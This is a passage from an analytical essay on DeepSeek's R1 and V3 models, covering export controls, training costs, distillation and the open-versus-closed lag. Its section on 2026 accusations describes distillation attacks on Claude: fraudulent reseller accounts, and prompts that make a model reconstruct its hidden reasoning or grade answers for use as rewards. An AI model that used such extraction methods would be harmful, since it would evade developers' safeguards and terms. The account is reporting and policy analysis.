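operations. Spread over the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for this phase, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. This is around a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is an ordinary rate for a large training run. The more detailed formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million chip-hours in total, against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Both checks take DeepSeek's word for the amount of text. As Amodei notes, outsiders can verify the size of V3 but not the number of tokens.

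Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just within American export controls. In October 2022, the United States had barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips, including the H100, which most American labs were about to adopt. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek got around much of this weakness by arranging V3's training so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Ball called the H800 the product of a flaw in the rules, which the government corrected in October 2023.

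Nvidia says it delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek also used some older A100 chips for pilot experiments. These may also have been legal purchases, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

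The dispute is about how many other chips DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated a total of 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H20 is weaker for training but good for running finished models, and Nvidia could still sell it to China in January 2025. The H100 had never been legal to sell there, so any that DeepSeek owned had very likely been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export rules. Amodei repeated the 50,000 figure but warned that it might not be true, and he corrected himself after telling interviewers that the chips were all H100s. Mowshowitz doubted that DeepSeek had trained on H100s at all.

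The figures of 2,048 and 50,000 are compatible because DeepSeek gives the number of chips used in one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total. If the larger number is right, DeepSeek was never very short of chips. Amodei guessed that the biggest American companies had only two or three times as many.

The export controls were much weaker than many people assumed when they took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. The controls stopped Nvidia from legally selling H100s to China, but they allowed H800 sales for about a year and couldn't affect chips already in China. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100, so steering DeepSeek toward it didn't achieve much. Amodei was therefore too generous when he took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, on the grounds that it would otherwise have bought only H100s.

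If the 2022 rules had had no gap, DeepSeek might have had only A100s, which do about a third as many operations per second as H800s. Training V3 would then have taken around 8 million chip-hours instead of 2.7 million, and somewhat more in practice because the A100 can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used to save time. On a hypothetical 5,000 A100s, that is at least 67 days. The many experiments leading up to V3 would also have been slower. Tighter rules would have delayed R1, perhaps by a lot, but I'm not confident they would have prevented it.

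Ball describes himself as a sceptic of export controls, but he did not think R1 counted against them. He doubted they could ever have stopped a single company from reaching a particular score on a test. He expected them to limit how many people China could serve, and to hold its companies back more as each generation of models needed more computing. Nvidia's next generation of chips, which China could not buy, had only just begun to reach data centres when R1 came out, so R1 could not show how much difference they would make.

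### What $5.6 million paid for

The most widely repeated figure about DeepSeek in January 2025 was the $5.6 million cost of training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It used the same method for R1 in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper that September.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
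| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Making a reasoning model out of V3-Base thus added about 5% to the bill.

DeepSeek never claimed this was all it had spent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Amodei's estimate of $1 billion for 50,000 chips works out at $20,000 each, so the 2,048 used for V3 would have cost about $40 million. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about model training, guessed that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. The Decoder reports that estimates for V3 alone run from tens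 of millions to several hundred million dollars. None of these estimates come from DeepSeek's accounts, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Comparisons with American companies went wrong in the same way. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compares DeepSeek's figure with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But Altman was talking about an earlier generation of models and didn't say what he was counting. A better comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 cost less, though he argued that the usual fall in costs could explain the difference.

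The cost matters to the futility argument because it affects how many developers could do what DeepSeek did. If anyone with $6 million could make a V3, some company would always be about to release one, and withholding Western weights would be futile. If it takes hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of chips and several years of practice, only a few dozen companies could do it, and governments could conceivably monitor or bargain with that many.

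No Western government could have cut off DeepSeek's funds. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned chips for its trading.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

Within days of the release, news reports said that OpenAI's researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence of this, but nobody published it.

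DeepSeek responded in September. Its researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the software company Hugging Face who had reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure it was true. But results from other labs that had tried DeepSeek's training method suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

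R1's reasoning seems the least likely part to have been copied. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, and R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI first showed o1 publicly.

DeepSeek admits that R1's base model, V3-Base, may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models, because many of the web pages in its training data contained answers those models had written. It says it did not add such answers on purpose. Ball thought that DeepSeek had probably trained on OpenAI's outputs, because V3 often claimed that OpenAI had made it. But V3 could have learned to say this from the same web pages, which weakens that evidence.

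DeepSeek's denials are least specific about the roughly 200,000 examples of writing, translation and factual answers in R1's third stage, some of which came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. If anyone at DeepSeek deliberately used ChatGPT's answers, they most likely did so here. Those answers would have improved the style of R1's replies more than its mathematical ability.

The accusations made in 2026 were much broader, and some were more detailed. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect outputs for R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

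Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, reports of the same activity from industry partners. It says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Others had Claude grade answers against criteria so DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The first technique may let a competitor obtain a usable imitation of a model's chain of thought even when the developer hides the original.

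Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. That is still enough to be useful, because DeepSeek trained all its distilled models on 800,000 examples and used 66,000 pairs of answers to train the model that rated R1's helpfulness.

Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. None of the accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. I find the account believable, mainly because it is specific and other American companies reported similar activity. But it is about Claude and later Chinese models, so it is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1.

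In April 2026, Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack (Mahmood 2026). He pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. Using external data is not the same as copying a rival, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes no deliberate use of OpenAI's outputs. An article in Just Security argued more cautiously that China's apparent gains in efficiency had not come from engineering alone, which may well be true of the models of 2026.

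The US government has made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China of distillation campaigns, as ASIS International reported in April. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026). The agencies' advisory named six companies, and by then Anthropic was accusing seven. But *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. Counting exchanges isn't enough to measure that, because it doesn't show how good the models would have been without them.

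### Whether anyone can control outputs

Companies had barely tried to control outputs when DeepSeek was training R1, so R1 is weak evidence about whether they could. The events of 2026 are better evidence, and they are not very encouraging for the companies. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that both companies had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

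If those allegations are right, Anthropic's safeguards had some effect, since its rivals went elsewhere, but one company can't do much alone because a distiller needs only one good model with weak protection. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged that companies might stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that this trade was much harder to catch.

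Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. I'm only half persuaded. Training on another model's outputs does take chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch, which is why distillation appeals to a company that is short of chips. Anthropic makes this point itself when it complains that distillation undermines the controls. Its better argument is that people shouldn't credit a Chinese model's progress to ingenuity alone, and dismiss chip controls on that basis, without knowing how much its developer took from American models.

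### What closed weights still achieve

R1 shows that keeping weights closed is not enough to stop an ability from spreading. DeepSeek had its own base model and a largely public method, and it knew that o1 worked, so it needed nothing that OpenAI kept private. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs, closed weights still didn't prevent this, because OpenAI was selling those outputs.

R1 is compatible with closed weights having caused a delay. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and about five weeks after the December version that R1 matched. If OpenAI had published the weights of each o1 version when it announced that version, everyone would have had them the same day. By this crude measure, keeping the weights closed caused a delay of between five weeks and four months. The true delay may be longer, because with o1's weights DeepSeek could have spent the autumn improving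 on o1 instead of catching up with it.

A few months made little difference with o1, which by most accounts couldn't do anything very dangerous, but they could matter a great deal with a model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them.

R1 left the controls on chips and outputs untested more than defeated. DeepSeek trained on chips that the rules still allowed when it bought them, and it was working at a stage of research that needed unusually few. A supporter of restriction can add that a developer needs every necessary ingredient, so a government only has to withhold one. On this argument, the one to withhold is advanced chips, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Ideas can't be physically contained, outputs leak, and DeepSeek didn't need anyone else's weights. Amodei thought smugglers might bring in tens of thousands of chips, but that a million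 would be hard to hide.

The tolerance side's best answer is that a lead at the frontier is the wrong thing to protect. Developers need fewer chips every year to reach any given level of ability, a trend Amodei relies on when he says V3 was not especially cheap. Chip controls may keep China away from the frontier for a long time, but they can't keep it below a fixed level of ability. If the danger begins at a fixed level, China will reach it later with the chips it has. Meanwhile, closed weights disadvantage researchers and small companies from the first day.

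I think that answer is right about prevention but doesn't refute the case for delay. It also overlooks DeepSeek's decision to release R1's weights, which no American control affected. DeepSeek could have kept R1 closed, as OpenAI did with o1. A second company would then have had the ability, but everyone else would still have been waiting for someone to publish it.

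## Did R1 spread reasoning ability to other developers?

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek put R1's weights online, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 397* that the release had made the proliferation of AI certain. He was thinking mainly of a side result in DeepSeek's paper, which he said people had overlooked, rather than of copies of R1. According to Clark, the result showed that training on about 800,000 examples of a reasoning model's work will turn almost any good ordinary model into a reasoning model.

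Clark thought this undid much of AI policy. A government that wanted to limit reasoning models would have to control the websites and paid interfaces through which companies serve their models, as well as chips and electricity, because other developers can train on any chain of thought that users can see. OpenAI had made such training harder by hiding o1's chains of thought. Now that anyone could download R1, Clark considered all such controls "moot", and wrote that capabilities worldwide had taken a "one-way ratchet forward".

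He was right that reasoning ability would spread quickly. It is harder to say how much of the spread R1 caused, because other reasoning models were already available and DeepSeek published its method on the same day as its weights.

### Learning from another model's working

DeepSeek distilled R1 by supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to train a language model on examples. Each example is a question *q* followed by R1's working and answer, a string of tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. At every point in the string, the training program checks what probability the smaller model gives to the token R1 wrote next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. In symbols, it reduces

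$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(c_t \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

A token adds 0.69 to this sum if the smaller model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

A model gets far more guidance this way than from reinforcement learning, where it writes a whole attempt and receives little more than a mark for the final answer. On a set of contest problems from 2024, R1's working averaged 8,793 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, so one distilled example can contain thousands of small corrections. (Clark's headline speaks of 800,000 "tokens", which would be about 90 such problems. He meant samples, as the text below it makes clear.)

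DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation from R1. In DeepSeek's earlier attempts with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, reinforcement learning made the answers longer and more repetitive but no better.

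### What DeepSeek got out of Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek's paper gives scores for its six small models only after distillation. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a paper by the chip maker Nvidia, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) give scores for the ordinary versions of three of these models.

| Starting model | AIME, ordinary version | AIME, distilled | GPQA Diamond, ordinary version | GPQA Diamond, distilled |
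|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 50.4% | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 70.0% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.7% | 72.6% | 49.0% | 62.1% |

The comparison is exact only for the 70B model. In the other two rows, the "ordinary version" is the chat model that most people used, while DeepSeek started from the base model it was built on. The gains are still very large. The ordinary small Llama scored no better than chance on GPQA, which has four options per question.

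The other three distilled models, all built on Qwen, scored 28.9% on the AIME with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 69.7% with 14 billion. The examples improve weak models as well as strong ones, but Clark's "pretty much any LLM" needs qualifying because how well a model reasons afterward depends on how capable it was before.

AIME scores from a single run can be noisy because the test has only 30 problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% across repeated runs of one of the distilled models. DeepSeek reduced this noise by averaging many attempts per question. A gain of 40 points is far too large to be explained by noise, but a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a real difference.

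The Llama models also became worse at following detailed instructions. On one test of this, Nvidia measured a drop from 92.1% to 85.1% for the 70B model and from 81.8% to 73.4% for the 8B. But for mathematics and code, people could now download a model with 32 billion weights that beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on four of the five tests DeepSeek reported.

Two of the six distilled models use weights released by Meta, an American company, to which DeepSeek, a Chinese company, added reasoning ability. Opponents of open release can fairly hold this against Meta, but if Meta had kept Llama closed, people would have got roughly the same thing from Alibaba's Qwen. The distilled Qwen 32B has less than half as many weights as the distilled Llama 70B, yet it scored slightly higher on the AIME and only about three points lower on GPQA.

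### What other developers made

DeepSeek published the distilled models but not the 800,000 examples used to train them or many of the training settings. (A later version of its paper says the data are public but gives "xxx" as the address.) Outsiders who wanted to repeat the work had to produce their own examples, and within about three months there were enough attempts for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

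Many groups collected mathematics and programming problems, had R1 solve them, threw out wrong or badly formatted solutions, and trained a Qwen model on the rest. Hugging Face ran the best-known of these projects, *Open R1*, in which R1 wrote two to four solutions to each of 220,000 mathematics problems. Its online repository has about 25,500 stars (users' bookmarks) and about 2,400 forks (users' copies of the code). Those numbers measure interest better than use, since starring a project takes one click.

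The early results were uneven. A 7B model trained on the Open-R1 examples scored 36.7% on the AIME, well below the 55.5% that DeepSeek had reached at that size. Other developers did better with models of 32 billion weights. OpenThoughts reached 68.0% with 114,000 examples. Light-R1, with about 79,000, and the AM project, with 1.4 million, both reached about 73%, level with DeepSeek's own distilled model. Zhang and colleagues warn that few of these groups reported checking properly for test questions among their training examples, and that several of the collections contained questions from MATH-500. The AIME scores are therefore probably more reliable than the MATH-500 scores.

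Other developers skipped this step and trained DeepSeek's distilled models further, which they could do only because they had the weights. DeepSeek had invited this by leaving reinforcement learning on those models to "the broader research community". *AgentMath* (2025) lists what several of them achieved on the 2024 AIME:

- DeepScaleR took the 1.5B model from 28.8% to 40.0%.
- POLARIS took the 7B model from 55.0% to 72.6%, which is what DeepSeek had needed 32 billion weights to reach.
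- Skywork-OR1 took the 32B model from 72.9% to 82.2%, slightly above R1's own 79.8%.

Fewer people modified the full R1, probably because of its size. R1 needs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips just to run, according to the company, and retraining it takes many more. R1 spread mostly through its smaller versions and its written answers.

Other groups used only the published method. TinyZero applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and Open-Reasoner-Zero and ByteDance's DAPO applied it to Qwen models with 32 billion. The phone maker Xiaomi used it on its own base model. Some of these groups used PPO, an older algorithm from OpenAI, instead of DeepSeek's. They took from R1 the idea that rewarding correct final answers is enough to teach a model to reason.

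Nearly every project in the survey started from a Qwen model or from one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen. Without Alibaba's open base models, most of these developers would have had nothing suitable to train on DeepSeek's examples, though Clark described the ratchet as DeepSeek's doing. Zhang and colleagues list nobody who repeated the training on V3-Base, although its weights had been public since December. Developers in those months mostly gained the ability to make small and medium-sized reasoning models.

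### How much of this needed R1?

The s1 project, which appeared at the end of the same month as R1, made a reasoning model using only 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues got those examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rather than R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was a closed Google model that showed its chain of thought to users.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" used Gemini to solve 59,029 questions, discarded those that a plain Qwen model could already answer, and picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. Fine-tuning a 32B Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with budget forcing, which stops the model from ending its chain of thought and adds the word "Wait", so that the model continues and often finds its mistake.

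Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the training set were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn a way of working, and it apparently did. The choice of questions mattered more than whether the solutions were correct. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave a score of 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which was barely better than training on the 1,000 the researchers had selected and took more than fifty times as much computing.

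The team later had R1 answer the same questions and trained a model, s1.1, on the answers. Comparing s1.1 with other versions of the 32B Qwen gives some idea of what R1 contributed.

| Source of the reasoning | Project | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary Qwen2.5 32B | none | 26.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepSeek's comparison | none | 47.0% |
| Alibaba's QwQ preview | Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% |
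| Google's Gemini | s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| R1 | s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| R1 | Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1 | Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0% |
| R1 | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Alibaba released the weights of its QwQ preview, which scored 50.0% on the AIME, in November 2024, two months before R1. Anyone could run the model and collect its chains of thought, as the makers of Sky-T1 did. Reasoning ability had therefore begun to spread by Clark's route before Clark described it, and no American control would have stopped it.

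Training on R1's output produced a much better math model than training on QwQ preview's. Bespoke-Stratos used R1 and Sky-T1 used QwQ preview, with the same number of examples. Bespoke-Stratos scored 20 points higher on the AIME and 93.0% against 82.4% on MATH-500, which is less subject to luck because it has 500 problems. The two models were nearly equal on science questions. The projects also differed in how they filtered their examples, among other things, so R1 may not account for the whole gap.

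R1 had no such advantage over Gemini. The two sets of 1,000 examples produced the same AIME score, and R1's set produced a MATH-500 score about a point higher. A closed model with a visible chain of thought was as useful to a small project as an open one. This supports Clark's general argument about what companies leak through their own websites, but it weakens his claim that R1 was the deciding factor. Google could have stopped the leak by hiding Gemini's reasoning or cutting off the accounts, whereas DeepSeek can't withdraw R1.

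The method would have become public without DeepSeek. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning and published a paper about it, but did not release the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues cite both companies' papers together as evidence that the approach works on a large scale.

Even so, a reasonable guess is that R1 brought strong open reasoning models forward by a few months in mathematics and somewhat longer in science, though reasoning ability would have spread without it. If DeepSeek had not released R1, developers in February 2025 would still have had QwQ preview and Gemini as teachers and Moonshot's paper as a guide. The best open reasoning model would probably have been s1, which scored 56.7% on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%. By May, when Nvidia published its comparison,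 Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B scored 79.5%, about the same as R1, but its 58.8% on GPQA was well below R1's 71.5%. Alibaba may have learned something from DeepSeek in the meantime, so without R1 this model might have come later or been weaker.

### The paper, the answers and the weights

If DeepSeek had published only its paper, other companies would still have learned which approaches to avoid. Muennighoff and colleagues mention that people trying to copy o1 had tried tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning, and groups of models working together. DeepSeek reported that it had got little from tree search or from scoring each step of the reasoning, and it recommended something simpler. This may have been the most useful part of the release for a laboratory with its own base model and plenty of chips, but it was less useful to a small group, as the 47.0% in the table suggests.

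For most of the distillation projects, the paper and paid access to R1 with its chain of thought visible would have been enough, without the weights. A thousand examples, or even 100,000, were affordable at DeepSeek's prices, and its terms allowed distillation. The spread of reasoning to small developers therefore owed a great deal to DeepSeek's decision to show R1's chain of thought, which was separate from its decision to release the weights.

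Releasing the weights gave developers like Skywork the distilled models as a starting point. It also let large users produce examples in bulk on their own machines, as Nvidia did when it had R1 attempt each of its mathematics problems 16 times. Finally, it made the supply of examples permanent, because no company can cut off access to R1. By contrast, Anthropic could at least try to block the companies it accused of distilling Claude in 2026.

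Nvidia's largest model came close to R1 after fine-tuning on examples from R1 and other models, but did not pass it. Nvidia regards a teacher model's ability as a ceiling for this kind of training, and needed reinforcement learning to go further. So other developers could use R1's answers to reach roughly R1's level, and the published method to go beyond it. Clark mentioned both, but called only the answers underhyped. The method is arguably more important to anyone worried about the most capable models, and keeping weights closed does less to protect it than to protect the answers.

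### Abilities that come out later

Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024. At that time, nobody outside the leading companies knew how to turn such a model into a strong reasoner, and anyone testing it for dangerous abilities would have tested it without strong reasoning ability. Nine months later, Nvidia had a reasoning version that outperformed R1.

Nvidia first cut the model from 405 billion weights to 253 billion by removing or shrinking the parts that contributed least relative to the computing they used, then retrained it on about 150 billion tokens to recover lost performance. It then fine-tuned the model on about 33 million examples, many of them from R1, and used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning in science and mathematics. The reinforcement learning took about 140,000 H100 hours, or $280,000 at $2 an hour, which happens to be almost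 what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together. Finally, Nvidia briefly trained the model on following instructions and on human preferences.

Even before Nvidia published, people on the safety community's forums had concluded that a developer that releases weights also releases whatever later methods can get out of them. A common proposal was to stop releasing open models before they could do AI research unaided, or copy themselves and survive on the internet without human help. The objection is that a model may fall short of these abilities when it is released but gain them two years later, once someone has found a cheap way to add what was missing and the weights are already widely distributed. On this view, regulators should judge a model by how much computing went into it, or by how well it predicts text, rather than by what it can do so far.

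There is fairly good evidence that base models already have the ability to reason before they are trained for it. Muennighoff and colleagues think their model gained this ability in its original training, and that 1,000 examples merely activated it. DeepSeek tested another possible explanation, that recent base models are only repeating the large amount of AI-written reasoning in their web training data. It used a 7B Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, which can't have copied o1's reasoning because OpenAI had not yet shown o1 to anyone. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's own chat version scored 7.9%.

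But "activated" doesn't describe everything that happened, because later methods added some ability to old weights as well as drawing some out. If the ability had been complete but dormant, 800,000 examples should have worked no better than 1,000, yet the 32B Qwen scored about 16 points higher on the AIME with the larger set. Nvidia found that programming scores were still rising when it increased its examples from 25,000 to 736,000. It also needed more than a thousand examples and $14 to get its result from Llama 3.1 405B.

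For a decision about release, that distinction matters less than how little extra work the improvement took. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024 and scored 25.8% on the AIME. About six weeks later, DeepSeek had raised its score to 70.0% by training it on examples that DeepSeek had already made for another purpose. A safety test in December that measured only the model's abilities at the time would have been out of date by the end of January.

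The proposed remedy, a limit based on training compute, is less convincing. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on some 15 trillion tokens, which means it took about eleven times as much compute as V3, by the same rule of thumb that gave 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Yet Llama's reasoning version was only a little better than R1, so a compute limit would have rated two models of similar ability very differently. People in the same discussions pointed out that such a limit would also have come too late for Llama, and some of them saw no alternative to a limit based on dangerous abilities, with a wide safety margin.

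The tolerance side can reply that the hidden ability in Llama added little marginal risk, because R1 was already free to download when Nvidia finished its model. The same will be true of any old model as long as newer and better ones keep appearing. Old weights matter most if the releases stop, so a government that banned new open models would still have to deal with whatever later methods can get out of downloaded copies of Llama 3.1 405B, V3, R1 and the Qwen models.

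## Did R1 show open models catching up with closed ones?

Better open models kept appearing after R1, and many others shared LeCun's view that they were overtaking closed ones. How far open models lag behind matters to both sides of the dispute. If the lag disappears, a company that keeps its weights closed no longer delays open access to new abilities. A lag of several months means that each new ability, including any dangerous one, appears first in a model that its developer can still monitor, restrict or withdraw.

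Whether open models were catching up with closed ones is a separate question from whether China was catching up with America. Either could have happened without the other, since until the summer of 2024 the best open models had come mostly from outside China. R1 was both open and Chinese, and much of the commentary in January 2025 treated this as a single piece of news.

### What people had expected

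Many people in AI governance had thought China was about two years behind. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year.

In 2025 a writer on one of the safety community's forums collected well-known members' statements about China that had since come to look wrong. One member had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. Another had written that China had neither the resources nor the wish to compete for human-level AI. The writer complained that all the errors underrated China and that hardly anyone had acknowledged them.

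Most of the people who replied rejected the charge. The member who had dismissed the non-Western risk said the remark came from a two-year-old podcast, recorded when only American companies were driving the race. Another had written only that a 793-page American report contained no evidence that China was racing towards human-level AI, and stood by that. Several commenters added that the main forecast had been about who would build dangerous AI first. They had thought China was unlikely to be first because it lacked chips and its government valued control, and China following a few months behind fits that forecast well enough.

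R1 fits one part of one of the disputed forecasts better than the other. The forecast said that Chinese science avoided daring leaps but did excellent follow-up work once it had a clear target, which describes R1 rather well. It also said that nobody in China was interested in spending heavily on AI, and even a defender of the forecast conceded that this had held up less well. When the writer asked the sceptics what would change their minds, the closest they came to an answer was a government project that gathered much of the country's computing power in one place. R1 was not such a project, so it is evidence about China's ability to follow but very little evidence about its intentions.

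The two-year figure was already out of date before R1. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, scored 129.4, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 129.3. Epoch AI had not yet calculated these scores at the time. OpenAI had also shown o1, a more advanced model than GPT-4o, a week before Alibaba's release.

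### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs were no surprise either. He focused on V3, the model R1 was built on, because he thought R1 was much less interesting as engineering.

In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei guessed that by 2025, with faster progress and better hardware, the factor was about 4. A company should therefore be able to match a year-old model for a quarter of the price. He also judged V3 weaker than the best American models of the year before, by about as much as if its developer had spent half as much on training. If *C*₀ is the cost of the older model, *t* the years since its training and *w* the allowance for weakness, the expected cost is

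$$C = \frac{C_0}{4^{t} \times w}$$

With *t* = 1 and *w* = 2, this comes to an eighth of *C*₀, so a Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones would be, in his words, "totally normal".

Suppose that Anthropic spent $30 million on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that DeepSeek trained V3 eight and a half months later, the middle of the range Amodei gave. Costs would have fallen by a factor of 2.7 by then, and the allowance for V3's weakness doubles this to 5.3. The expected cost is then $5.6 million, the same figure DeepSeek reported. The exact match is luck, since Amodei gave no exact figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the allowance is a guess, but DeepSeek's number is clearly not absurd.

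If V3 was as good as Sonnet, no allowance for weakness is needed, so *w* is 1 and the expected price rises to about $11 million. DeepSeek would then have beaten the trend by a factor of two, which is six months of progress at Amodei's rate. Keeping the allowance but using the 2020 factor of 1.68 gives an expected price of about $10 million.

Anthropic sold two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face's website, accused Amodei of mixing them up. The post argued that he dated Sonnet by the training of the original, but that the version much better than V3 at programming was the October 2024 update. Epoch AI's scores give this objection some support. The original Sonnet scored 130.0, V3 133.1 and the update 134.4. The margins of error are several points wide, but the scores show little sign that V3 was weaker than the original.

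This also affects the first of two claims in Amodei's essay that outsiders can check, that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He measured the gap between training dates. By release date, V3 came six months after the original Sonnet. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to score as high as V3 was o1-preview, the early version of o1, which was only three and a half months older. Amodei's range is defensible, though two of these three comparisons put V3 less far behind.

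Even if Amodei was right about the costs, a model can fit the industry's cost curve and still be a surprise. One could predict from the curve that somebody would build a cheaper equivalent of last year's best model, but not that a Chinese company would do it first and give the result away. Amodei himself called it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was first.

### Six weeks or thirteen months

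The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on which two models one compares. These are some reasonable pairs, with Epoch AI's scores in brackets.

| Closed model | Open model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (136.0), 12 September 2024 | R1 (139.9), 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| o1 (142.8), 5 December 2024 | R1 (139.9), 20 January 2025 | 46 days |
| o1 (142.8), 5 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (145.8), 25 July 2025 | 232 days |
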